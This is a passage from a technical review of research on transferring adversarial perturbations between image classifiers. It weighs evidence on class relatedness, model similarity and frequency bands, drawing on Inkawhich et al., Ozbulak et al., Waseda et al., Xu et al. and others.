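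Classifiers divide unfamiliar objects among similar labels. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022) gives an example in which a network trained on ImageNet classifies clean pictures from a different collection. For artistic pictures of alarm clocks, the network's probabilities were 0.54 for "analog clock", 0.14 for "stop watch" and 0.08 for "wall clock". For beds, they were 0.25 for "quilt", 0.13 for "studio couch" and 0.09 for "four-poster". An attacker who counted only "studio couch" as a success would underestimate how strongly the network connects beds with furniture.

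Inkawhich and colleagues avoided this difficulty with dogs by accepting either of the victim's dog classes, and 92% of the errors for that pair were classified as one of those two. They did not do the same for arthropods. Counting "beetle", "crab" and "butterfly" together would make the comparison with snakes fairer.

Competition from "crab" and "butterfly" could explain some of the low rate for "beetle". If each had received as many images as "beetle", the three labels together would have received 17.1% of the images, or 37% of the errors. That is three times the share for "beetle" alone, but still well below the 55% for "spider" from "beetle" in Test 2. Competition could account for the rest only if "crab" or "butterfly" received more images than "beetle". "Crab" is plausible, because a crab has long legs spread around a compact body and arguably looks more like a spider than a beetle does.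 If the missing errors did go to "crab", they would support the idea of a shared body plan despite the low rate for "beetle". However, the pair of "spider" and "crab" was not among the 11 strongest correspondences, which suggests that the VGG19 labelled clean spiders "beetle" more often than "crab".

Two comparisons with the "insect" proxy help to separate competition from resemblance. In Test 1, perturbations towards "insect" produced "beetle" for 32.0% of images, against 5.7% for perturbations towards "spider". The victims, the target and the competing labels were the same, so competition alone cannot explain the gap, and the choice of proxy must matter too. Beetles are insects, with six legs and antennae like the animals in the "insect" class, so this result fits the idea that closer relatives share more features.

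The second comparison keeps the proxy and changes the target. Based on body plan alone, "insect" should lead to "beetle" more readily than to "spider", because spiders have eight legs and no antennae. FDA gave the opposite result, with "spider" receiving 80% of the errors in Test 2 and "beetle" only 47% in Test 1. This is what competition between classes would produce, since "spider" had no arthropod rivals. But the difference nearly disappears with TMIM, which gave 25% for "spider" and 27% for "beetle". The TMIM results for the other pairs are consistent with FDA's. Among the five animal pairs under TMIM, "snake" from "lizard" had the largest share, at 39%, and "beetle" from "spider" the smallest, at 10%.

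The surrogates also had different classes in the two tests, which affects what they learn about each animal, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two directions in any simple way. The Test 1 surrogates had to distinguish spiders from insects. Jointed legs are little help with that because both animals have them, so a surrogate might rely instead on the web, which four of the five kinds of spider in the class build and which is no evidence for a beetle. This could explain why the spider perturbations did so badly. But the Test 2 surrogates had to distinguish beetles from three other groups of arthropods (insects, butterflies and crabs), so they should have relied even more on features peculiar to beetles, and their perturbations transferred better.

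For boats, "train" may be a rival. The Test 1 victims have a "train" class, and a container ship somewhat resembles a freight car. In Test 2, "train" is one of the surrogate's classes instead, and the share of errors on "large vehicle" rises from 4% to 13%. The target still has a rival in Test 2, though, because the victims also have a "small vehicle" class.

### Why the snake result does not single out texture

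Lizards and snakes both have scales, but they also both have long bodies and tails, and people often photograph them on the same kinds of ground. A perturbation towards "lizard" could add any of these features to a picture. Inkawhich and colleagues offered scales as one thing the two classes may share and did not say that their shapes were unrelated. The pair illustrates shared texture but does not isolate it from the other shared features.

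The explanation also gives no reason to expect "snake" to do better than "beetle", because it lists two sources of correspondence but not their strengths. It comes closest to a prediction in the suggestion that shared textures may matter especially, because networks may learn textures first. If so, pairs with a distinctive common texture should be the easiest to attack. The lizard result fits this, but the vehicle result fits less well. Perturbations towards "small vehicle" had a higher targeted success rate than those towards "lizard", and 86% of the errors they caused fell on the target. Cars and pickups share wheels, windscreens and headlights with ambulances and school buses, but their painted panels are mostly smooth.

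Another pair is hard to attribute to either of the features that Inkawhich and colleagues named. Perturbations towards "fish" produced "crab" for 25.0% of images, more than four times the rate at which perturbations towards "spider" produced "beetle", even though a fish has no exoskeleton or jointed limbs. Perturbations towards "turtle" produced "crab" at almost the same rate, 25.1%, but turtles, like crabs, have hard shells. Fish and crabs may share only their surroundings, such as water, rock and sand, which a classifier can use as evidence just as it uses scales.

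### The effect of the starting photograph

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the starting photograph. For "snake" from "lizard", Inkawhich and colleagues found a targeted success rate of 84% when the starting photograph showed a monkey and 32% when it showed clothing. For "beetle" from "insect", the rate ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. They attributed these differences to unforeseen interactions between the features of the starting photograph and those of the target.

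Some photographs are easier to disturb than others. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, took 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They applied ordinary noise and contrast changes, which aim at no particular error, within a generous limit of 38/255. About half of the photographs changed label on at least one network. Untargeted transfer rates differed greatly between adversarial perturbations that started from these fragile photographs and those that started from the rest. Even between random samples of 1,000 photographs, the rate differed by up to 12.5%.

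If monkeys are more fragile than clothing, the victim models would have stopped predicting "monkey" more often, which would raise the targeted success rate even without any special affinity between monkeys and snakes. Fragility can't be the whole cause, because it would put the starting classes in roughly the same order whatever the target, and Inkawhich and colleagues found that the order changed from one pair to another. They reported only targeted success rates for each starting class, not error rates, so we can't tell how much of the gap between monkeys and clothing comes from lost labels and how much from a stronger pull towards "snake".

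The starting photographs also matter for the comparison between tests. They included monkeys, dogs and trains in Test 1, and birds, cats and fish in Test 2. Of the classes that supplied photographs in Test 1 for "beetle" from "spider", only big cats, big game, fungi, large vehicles, clothing, sports balls, computers and snakes are in both victims' lists. Part of the difference between the two directions could therefore come from the starting photographs. This effect can be large, since starting classes within one pair differed by 50 points.

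### Is correspondence necessary?

Inkawhich and colleagues concluded from the weaker pairs that a strong correspondence on clean photographs is not enough for a high targeted success rate. Their results support this well. All 11 pairs in Test 1 had strong correspondences, yet the targeted success rate was below 15% for four of them: "beetle" from "spider", "large vehicle" from "boat", "monkey" from "mustelid" and "clothing" from "instrument". The failures occurred on all six victim models, apart from a few rates of about 20% for "monkey".

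They further suggested that reliable targeted transfer with their method requires a strong correspondence between classes. For example, they saw no reason to expect success with "big game" from "bird", because those classes hardly correspond. This is plausible, but they selected every pair they attacked for its strong correspondence, so their results can't show whether it is necessary. Of the 225 possible combinations of a surrogate class and a victim class in each test, they reported 11 in Test 1 and 10 in Test 2.

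Their published rates do rule out some exceptions. Perturbations towards "lizard" made the victims mislabel 69.8% of images, with 56.5% of all images labelled "snake". That leaves 13.3% for the other 13 wrong labels together, so no weakly corresponding class can have received more than that. The remainder is 11.3% for perturbations towards "insect", after subtracting images labelled "spider", and 10.5% for perturbations towards "small vehicle", after subtracting those labelled "large vehicle". For these proxies, nearly all the successful transfer went to a class with a strong correspondence, as the claim predicts.

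The same calculation does not settle the question for the weaker pairs. With "spider" as the proxy, 40.2% of the images received a wrong label other than "beetle", and with "boat" as the proxy, 57.8% received a wrong label other than "large vehicle". Those errors may have been scattered, or many may have gone to a single class that had little correspondence with the proxy. Inkawhich and colleagues could have settled this by counting how often each wrong label appeared in the attacks they had already run. The counts would form a second matrix, for perturbed images instead of clean ones, and comparing the two would show whether the victim models classify a picture perturbed towards "spider" as they classify a picture of a spider.

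A strong correspondence is probably not necessary for untargeted transfer, which needs only a wrong label. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained surrogates and victims with anything from none to all of their classes in common. The success of untargeted attacks did not vary with class overlap as one would expect, and the pattern differed between datasets. The experiment doesn't test the claim about targeted transfer, but it gives reason not to assume that sharing more classes always increases transfer.

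### What the experiment left untested

The wording of the explanation makes it hard to test on these four animals. Its two "low-frequency" examples are thin jointed legs and the exoskeleton. The legs are partly fine detail, and the exoskeleton is not clearly a matter of shape, because a beetle's shell appears in a photograph as both a rounded outline and a glossy surface with small, sharp highlights.

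The example of scales has the opposite problem. The "snake" class includes boa constrictors and rock pythons, whose skins have large blotches as well as small scales, and the "lizard" class includes banded geckos. In a close photograph, a blotch or band can be dozens of pixels wide and therefore mostly low-frequency. So proof that the victim models responded to a reptile skin pattern in the perturbation would not show that they responded to its high frequencies.

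Inkawhich and colleagues could have tested this explanation more directly with a frequency filter. They could have removed the high frequencies from each perturbation, rescaled it to the same limit and attacked the victims again, then repeated this with the low frequencies removed instead. If the explanation is right and the two examples are typical, removing the high frequencies should weaken the "snake" from "lizard" attack more than the "spider" from "beetle" attack, and removing the low frequencies should do the reverse.

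They did not vary shape and texture separately either. Doing so would require different pictures, such as lizard outlines filled with fur, or patches of scales with no animal outline. If the victims still labelled the patches "snake", texture alone would be enough for the correspondence. Every lizard in the actual photographs has both a lizard's outline and a lizard's skin, so neither the matrix nor the attacks can separate the two.

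Inkawhich's dissertation, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (2021), includes the experiment as a chapter with the same sections as the paper, none of which is about frequency or texture. The dissertation's introduction describes the attack as using "shared features from conceptually similar classes". This more general description fits the results for insects and beetles, but it does not specify which frequencies those features occupy.

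## How far transfer follows the similarity of classes

The explanation based on low and high frequencies assumes that the relatedness of classes affects transfer, and is an attempt to identify the features responsible. Relatedness could affect a transferred error in two ways. A victim model may label a perturbed tabby "Egyptian cat" because the photograph resembled an Egyptian cat before the attack. It may also label a perturbed bus "big cat" because the perturbation, which the attacker aimed at "house cat", added feline features. Inkawhich and colleagues' suggestion applies to cases like the bus, where the proxy class is related to the target class. Several other experiments on class similarity measure cases like the tabby, where the photograph's own class is related to the wrong label.

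### Errors close to the original class

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong labels victims assign when untargeted transfer succeeds. They reused the perturbed images from their study of fragile photographs, which had 19,025 starting photographs and seven networks. Five were convolutional networks and two were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Each perturbation targeted one selected class on the surrogate, and they counted untargeted transfer when the victim assigned a wrong label other than that class.

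They collected 289,244 perturbed images that transferred. For 71% of these, the victim's wrong label was among the five classes it had ranked highest for the clean photograph. (The paper also gives a count of 215,717, which would be 75%, but its tables agree on 71%.) The correct class ranked first, so 71% of the errors went to the four classes ranked just below it. Those four would have received 0.4% if the errors had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels. The second- and third-ranked classes alone received almost 60%.

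In most cases, then, the victim model switched to a label that it had already assigned a relatively high probability on the clean image. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph a probability of 0.80 for "tabby" and 0.12 for "Egyptian cat". A perturbation can make "Egyptian cat" the top label by weakening the evidence for "tabby" enough, even if nothing in the perturbation resembles an Egyptian cat.

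Ozbulak and colleagues also grouped classes using the WordNet hierarchy and counted how often the wrong label was in the same group as the correct one. A group of *n* classes contains *n* − 1 of the 999 possible wrong labels, so if errors were spread evenly, (*n* − 1)/999 of them would stay in the group. The table compares this baseline with the published rates.

| Group of the original class | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected from an even spread |
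|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Lizards | 11 | 43.5% | 1.0% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Garments | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Organisms make up two fifths of ImageNet's classes, so the 90.0% for organisms is weaker evidence than the results for small groups. Predictions for felines stayed within the feline group about 43 times as often as they would if spread evenly across all classes, and predictions for arachnids stayed within the arachnid group about 65 times as often.

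By a rough count, errors also transfer between more distant relatives, such as spiders and beetles, more often than chance would predict. ImageNet has 47 arthropod classes: 27 insects, 9 arachnids, 9 crustaceans and two others. Photographs of insects, arachnids and crustaceans produced 12,709 transferred errors, and between 1,473 and 1,964 of these (12% to 15%) went to an arthropod from a different group. The range arises because the tables don't list the two other classes separately. An even spread across classes would give about 3%. Errors stayed within the original group much more often, in about 54% of cases.

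Mechanisms are an exception. Errors on mechanisms stayed within the group barely more often than chance, probably because WordNet groups mechanisms by function rather than appearance. But 52.4% of these errors went to one of the two classes that the victim had ranked just behind the correct one. The victim's ranking of a clean photograph therefore predicts its errors even where WordNet's categories do not. This evidence supports Inkawhich and colleagues' decision to pick proxies with a matrix of the victim's predictions instead of WordNet.

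These results have two limits as evidence about relatedness. An even spread is an easy baseline to beat, since networks wrongly assign some labels to all kinds of pictures. A stricter baseline would be the rate at which photographs of unrelated objects, such as buses, are misclassified as felines, but Ozbulak and colleagues did not publish it. They also checked the networks after every step of an attack, which would favour neighbouring labels because an image could count as a success at its first error, when it had moved least from its original class.

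The results mainly describe cases like the tabby. Each perturbation had its own target class, but the errors studied were misclassifications into classes similar to the original. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, perturbations towards "lizard" often produced "snake" from photographs as different as monkeys and clothing. Similarity to the original class can't explain why such different photographs often received the same label.

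### When two models make the same mistake

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Waseda and colleagues compared the wrong labels that the surrogate and the victim assign to the same perturbed image. They count a "same mistake" if both models label a perturbed cat "dog", and a "different mistake" if the surrogate labels it "dog" and the victim labels it "frog". They tested many pairs of networks on three collections of small images with ten classes each. Perturbations tended to cause same mistakes, but a considerable share of different mistakes remained across models and attacks.

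Transfer depended strongly on how similar the two models were. Waseda and colleagues estimated the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where a network switches from one label to another. The closer the boundaries were, the more errors transferred and the more often the two models agreed on the wrong label. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) had already found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions as well as those an attacker would choose. They also estimated that adversarial perturbations span about 25 dimensions around an image and that two models share a significant fraction of these. A perturbation that crosses the surrogate's boundary is therefore likely to cross the victim's too, regardless of how the features involved look to a person.

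Transfer also varies a good deal when the classes are identical. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports attacks between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models. Perturbations computed on a VGG-16 transferred very well to an Inception-v2, but those computed on the Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG. Both models had the same 1,000 classes, so class similarity cannot explain the difference. Experiments that compare related and unrelated classes therefore need to keep the pair of models fixed, or differences between models could be mistaken for an effect of relatedness.

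#### The aircraft test

To study similar classes, Waseda and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of aircraft in 100 variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. The classes all look alike, so a perturbation that merely disturbed the picture could easily lead each model to predict a different variant. Untargeted perturbations nevertheless often led the models to the same wrong variant, and Waseda and colleagues inferred that these perturbations push a picture towards specific classes. Some of the agreement could have a simpler cause, though. Ozbulak and colleagues' results make it plausible that both models rank the same variant second for a clean photograph, in which case they will often agree once the correct variant no longer ranks first.

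Targeted perturbations led models to make the same mistake less often. When the perturbations were transferred from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16, the models agreed on 9.4%, 6.0% or 9.8% of errors, depending on the attack. If errors were spread evenly across classes, the models would agree on about 1%.

Different mistakes are more relevant to transfer between models with no common classes. A victim without a "spider" class cannot repeat the surrogate's mistake of "spider", so every success in the 2021 experiment was a different mistake that went to a related class. In the aircraft test, when an untargeted perturbation produced two different labels, both tended to be variants from the same manufacturer. Waseda and colleagues took this to mean that the victim recognised the features of one class as those of a similar class. Inkawhich and colleagues propose something similar for spiders and beetles.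 But Waseda and colleagues read the pattern from a plot and gave no percentage. A manufacturer with many variants would also receive many errors by chance.

With targeted perturbations, different mistakes went to other manufacturers more often. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack may use features specific to the surrogate because it has to reach one particular class. They add that the differences between targeted and non-targeted attacks are not fully understood. Their suggestion fits the low success rates of TMIM, the output-layer attack, between models with no common classes. It fits FDA less well, since FDA is also targeted but often produced a related label.

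#### Why models can disagree about the same features

Waseda and colleagues explain different mistakes by the weight that each model gives to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. They illustrate this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the true label *y* is either +1 or −1, and each of 1,000 features has an average value of 0.11*y*, with random variation of standard deviation 1. One feature alone is almost useless, but the sum of many is a good guide to the label. Two classifiers, A and B, use the same features with opposite preferences:

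$$s_A = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} i\,x_i, \qquad s_B = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} (1001-i)\,x_i$$

Each model predicts the label from the sign of its score, and each is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker then shifts the first 500 features so that their average becomes −0.11*y*. Those features have 25% of the total weight in A and 75% in B, so A is still right more than 90% of the time, but B less than 10%.

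The example has only two labels, so it shows how one model can resist a perturbation that fools another. Waseda and colleagues argue that the same difference in weights could lead two models to different wrong answers when there are more labels. For spiders and beetles, two networks could both detect jointed legs and still respond differently to a perturbation that adds them. Predicting transfer therefore requires knowing how much each network relies on a shared feature, as well as whether both detect it.

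### Transfer without any related class

Perturbations can also transfer between models whose classes are unrelated. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, ranks transfer between networks trained for different tasks as harder than transfer between architectures or between training sets.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a version perturbed within a fixed limit. The generator learned to move the surrogate's output for a perturbed image away from the surrogate's output for the clean one, while the surrogate stayed unchanged. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 pages of comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, then applied them to ImageNet photographs and measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes.

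The highest rates, near 99%, come from surrogates that had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For example, a generator trained on paintings against a VGG-16 surrogate changed a VGG-19's label for 99% of photographs. The paintings were unlike the victim's training data, but both models had learned the same classes from the same photographs, so in that respect this is ordinary transfer.

A harder test used ChexNet, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. Its labels are unrelated to ImageNet's. The table gives the fooling rates at a limit of 16/255, which the 2021 experiment also used.

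| Source of the perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 33.8% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 62.1% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 66.5% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Generator trained on comics | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |

All the generators fooled the networks more often than noise did, so some transfer occurs without a related class. ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, but the ImageNet DenseNet-121 had the lowest fooling rates, which is evidence against a shared architecture as the cause. The effect is modest when both the labels and the images come from a different domain. With perturbations limited to 10/255, the fooling rate of the generator trained on X-rays was only about four percentage points higher than that of noise on the ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121, though it was 17 points higher on the VGG-19.

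Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, removed even more of what the attacker normally knows. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's classes, its training images or the size of the images it accepts. They trained a single surrogate on several collections so that confusing it would also confuse other models. The attack needs no labels. It raises the entropy of the surrogate's output, which is highest when the surrogate gives every class the same probability:

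$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\sum_j d_j \log d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the probability of class *j*. The resulting perturbations looked alike for very different photographs and consisted mainly of three sine waves, one each for the red, green and blue channels of the image. Qin and colleagues then built perturbations from three sine waves alone, choosing the frequency, direction and starting point of each wave. These perturbations worked about as well as the original attack and also disrupted programs that locate objects in pictures.

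A sine wave contains no object features such as legs or scales, so this kind of transfer doesn't depend on features that two classes share. It also doesn't show that classes share a frequency band, because the waves work on pictures of any class.

#### Why this leaves targeted transfer open

Naseer et al. and Qin et al. measured only untargeted success in these tests. A general disturbance that spread errors evenly over the wrong labels could explain many of the errors in the 2021 experiment, but not the 56.5% of images labelled "snake" after perturbations towards "lizard".

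The published rates from 2021 also count against the alternative explanation that a perturbation pushes most images towards the same label, whatever class the attacker targeted. In Test 1, perturbations towards "small vehicle" produced "large vehicle" for 65.3% of images, while those towards "lizard" can have done so for at most 13.3%, the share not classified as "snake". Similarly, perturbations towards "small vehicle" can have produced "snake" for at most 10.5% of images.

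The victims were the same in both cases and the starting photographs came from almost the same classes, so the large difference in results came from the choice of proxy. Only the related proxy worked. This is the best evidence in the 2021 results that relatedness matters to targeted transfer, though it covers only the strongest pairs.

### A surrogate that takes its target in words

An attacker with a fixed-class surrogate has to look for a proxy. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching images and texts close together. CLIP can classify images with any set of labels by choosing the label whose list is most similar to the image's, so an attacker can target "hen" or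 "road" by typing the word.

Xu and colleagues computed a single perturbation for each target and added it to every photograph. Their attacker knew the victim model's class names but had none of its training images and never submitted a picture to it. For attacks on ImageNet models, the attacker used photographs from a larger collection, with the victim's classes removed.

The method compares changes instead of whole images. It measures how the perturbation δ moves an image *x* in CLIP's representation and how the meaning would have to move from the image's own label *y* to another label *c*:

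$$D_x = E_I(x+\delta) - E_I(x), \qquad D_c = E_T(c) - E_T(y)$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are the parts of CLIP that process images and texts. The perturbation should move the image in the direction of the target *t* and away from the directions of the victim's other labels, so the attack minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(D_x, D_t)}}{e^{\cos(D_x, D_t)} + \sum_{n \neq t} e^{\cos(D_x, D_n)}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking differences removes whatever the clean and perturbed images have in common, such as a blue tint across the whole collection. Random rotations, shifts and covered patches during the search keep the perturbation from depending on details of CLIP.

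With "hen" as the target, the targeted success rate averaged 67.1% over 23 ImageNet models. The perturbation limit was 32/255, twice that of the 2021 experiment. In a comparison over seven families of models, halving the limit to 16/255 reduced the average from 69.7% to 30.4%. A single perturbation worked on photographs of many classes, so these errors can't all have gone to classes similar to the original. The perturbation must have added something that raises the "hen" score in most of the attacked models.

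This differs from the 2021 experiment's transfer between related classes because CLIP, the surrogate, had almost certainly learned the target class itself. It was trained on billions of captioned images, which presumably include many hens and roads. The closest 2021 counterparts are therefore pairs with the same class on both sides, such as "barn" from "barn". Xu and colleagues also tried less exact names, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane" and "heavy-duty lorry" for "truck", and the success rates fell by no more than five points. But these are other names for the same thing, while the 2021 experiment also paired different things, such as a spider and a beetle.

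When Xu and colleagues left out the victim's other labels and only moved the image towards the target, success on ImageNet ResNets fell from 77.6% to 20.4%. This agrees with the earlier finding for FDA that information about class boundaries helps when the surrogate's boundaries match the victim's. It also suggests that adding features of the target is often not enough unless they favour the target over competing classes.

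#### Differences between target classes

The attacks' success depended heavily on the target. Xu and colleagues attacked five classes of CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel images in 100 classes. The table gives results for four of them, averaged over the networks in each family. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Target class | ResNet | VGG | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 95.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
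| tiger | 87.0% | 80.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| cup | 65.3% | 75.8% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| road | 14.6% | 26.5% | 93.1% | 87.1% |

"Labrador retriever" was similarly difficult on ImageNet, averaging 23.0%, while "jeans" and "sombrero" reached almost 70%. Xu and colleagues suggest that classifiers recognise some classes by robust features, "like colors or some low-frequency features", that adversarial perturbations cannot easily imitate. They credit the idea to earlier work and did not test it, which they could have done by filtering the perturbations or changing the colours of the images.

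The transformers' results for "road" suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The same kind of perturbation that failed on the ResNets succeeded for 93.1% of images on the ViTs, so it contained enough evidence of a road for some classifiers. The difficulty of the target therefore depended at least partly on the victim model. The convolutional networks may rely on colour or broad layout for "road" while the transformers use something else, but the success rates alone can't establish this.

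The gap could have other causes. The CLIP model was a vision transformer, so the attack might work better on other transformers. The transformers had also been pretrained on other images before Xu and colleagues adapted them to CIFAR-100, and they were much more accurate on clean pictures. Architecture alone is an unlikely cause, because transformers were not easier to attack on ImageNet. For "hen", the average was 63.4% on the ViTs and 40.8% on the Swins, compared with 77.2% on the ResNets.

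Competing labels could explain the Labrador result without reference to frequency. The target was among the victims' five most likely labels for 63.4% of images but came first for only 23.0%. A perturbation that makes an image look generally like a dog supports all of ImageNet's many dog breeds. The gap was smaller for "hen", which was in the top five for 95.5% of images and first for 69.7%, and Xu and colleagues point to similar labels such as "rooster" and "partridge". A similar class can therefore help an attacker who has to use it as a proxy, but it can also hinder the attack when it is one of the victim's other labels.

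### Why relatedness does not identify a frequency band

Class similarity predicts which wrong label a victim model will give better than it predicts whether the model will make an error. Perturbations built from three sine waves, or produced by a generator trained on X-rays, can cause errors without any related class. But errors near an image's original label, and many of the successful targeted attacks from 2021, resulted in labels that a person would call related.

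Adversarial perturbations would transfer more often between related classes whichever frequencies were responsible, because related classes usually resemble each other in several ways. House cats and big cats share the shape of the head and body, which is mostly coarse structure in a close photograph, and they also share whiskers and fine fur. Perturbations towards "house cat" should therefore produce "big cat" more often than "train" whether only low frequencies transferred or only high ones. Since related pairs are more alike than unrelated pairs in every frequency band, comparing the two can't show which band is responsible.

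Comparing different groups of related classes also doesn't show whether low or high frequencies matter more. Scales could stand for high frequencies and jointed legs for low ones, but snakes and arachnids gave similar results in Ozbulak and colleagues' data: 53.1% of errors on snake images went to another snake class, and 52.3% of errors on arachnid images went to another arachnid class. Even a large difference would have been ambiguous, since the groups also differ in size, background and the number of similar classes outside the group.

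Inkawhich and colleagues proposed shared "low-frequency" features as one reason why related classes correspond, while Xu and colleagues suggested that perturbations do not easily reproduce such features. Both could be true. A victim model might label clean boats "large vehicle" because of their broad shape, yet be unaffected by a perturbation towards "boat" because it doesn't reproduce that shape. This would fit the strong correspondence and weak attack that Inkawhich and colleagues found for that pair, but the features behind the correspondence would then not be the ones that transfer.

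## Experiments that confine perturbations or models to one frequency band

Filtering can separate low from high frequencies, which comparisons between classes cannot do. A researcher can confine a perturbation to one frequency band, or train a model on pictures that contain only one band, and measure how well perturbations still work. None of the experiments below combined filtering with the 2021 design, but they give evidence about which frequencies ordinary classifiers use and which ones a perturbation needs to transfer.

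### Perturbations confined to one band

Several earlier attacks had done well with low-frequency perturbations, and Sharma and colleagues wanted to know why. The cause could be the frequencies themselves, or any restriction might help by giving the attacker a smaller space to search. They compared four masks, each of which keeps the same number of the perturbation's cosine coefficients and sets the others to zero:

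$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(m \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

Here *m* is a grid of ones and zeros, ⊙ multiplies each coefficient by the matching entry of *m*, and DCT and IDCT are the cosine transform and its inverse. The attacker computes the gradient through the mask, so the attack searches for the best perturbation within a band instead of filtering a finished one.

The low mask kept the slowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction. To keep about the same number of coefficients, the high mask kept only those among the fastest 29 frequencies in at least one direction. By the same calculation, the middle mask kept a ring from about the 191st frequency to the 230th. The fourth mask kept randomly chosen rows and columns. The "middle" band is therefore already fine detail, with about three pixels per wave, and only the random mask sampled frequencies between the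 128th and the 191st.

In the main comparisons, the low-frequency mask always had a higher success rate than the other three masks, so a smaller search space doesn't explain its success. It also beat an unrestricted perturbation against some victim models but not others.

Five of the victims had defences. One was a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images with their correct labels. The other four processed images before passing them to that network, using a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shifts and rotations, or median smoothing. These steps came from the four best defences in a 2017 competition. Sharma and colleagues tested 20 pairs of surrogates and defended victims, and found that untargeted low-frequency perturbations transferred much better than unrestricted ones. The four extra steps added almost no protection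 against the low-frequency perturbations.

The sixth victim model, NasNet, was undefended. When the surrogates were also undefended, low-frequency perturbations transferred to it no better than unrestricted ones. Sharma and colleagues concluded that undefended networks share weaknesses well beyond the low frequencies, and that adversarial training mostly removes the weaknesses outside the low band. They left open whether robustness to low frequencies is inherently difficult or whether adversarial training produces too few low-frequency perturbations to learn from.

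Inkawhich and colleagues used only undefended models, so the NasNet result is the relevant one for their experiment. That result shows no special role for low frequencies in transfer, but it covers only untargeted errors. Targeted perturbations failed to transfer to the defended models with or without the low-frequency mask, even at a limit of 32/255.

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies weakened attacks on small images. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The table gives the network's error rates.

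| Slowest frequencies kept in each direction | Surrogate with adversarial training | Surrogate with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The victim model mislabelled 12.9% of clean test images, and perturbations from the normally trained surrogate barely changed that rate at any setting. Perturbations from the adversarially trained surrogate became weaker with every reduction.

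### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds unchanged to every photograph. The patterns Xu and colleagues computed for "hen" and "road" are examples. Sharma and colleagues found low frequencies the most useful band for perturbations tailored to one image, but Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, found that universal perturbations depend on high frequencies.

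Each pattern was computed on ImageNet's training photographs, within a limit of 10/255, and tested on the validation photographs. On a VGG19, an unfiltered pattern changed 94.4% of labels. A high-pass pattern, which lacks the waves that repeat fewer than 30 times across the picture, still changed 90.1%. Across five networks, high-pass patterns changed fewer labels than unfiltered ones, by between 0.3 percentage points (on a VGG16) and 8.3 (on a ResNet-152). Patterns forced to be smooth changed considerably fewer labels.

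These rates are evidence about what a single classifier responds to, not about transfer, because Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed each pattern on the network they then attacked. Most of a photograph's energy lies in low and medium frequencies, and a universal pattern has to override any photograph it is added to. In another test, the researchers added filtered picture content to photographs and varied its frequency and strength. At equal strength, higher-frequency content influenced the network's output more.

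Fine detail in a photograph may offer some protection. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues aimed a universal perturbation at "red panda" on VGG19, it succeeded on about 40% of photographs from the most resistant classes and on all photographs from the least resistant ones. The most resistant classes had fine repeated patterns, such as a peacock's feathers, and the least resistant had large plain areas, such as a white washbasin. They also ranked all 1,000 classes by attack success and by high-frequency content, and report a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the two rankings. That number is hard to interpret, because two unrelated rankings of 1,000 items have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 unless each is first centred on its mean. The finding therefore rests mainly on example pictures from eight classes at each extreme. It also fits poorly with the 2021 experiment, in which photographs of furry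 monkeys were classified as "snake" far more often than photographs of clothing were.

### Models trained on filtered images

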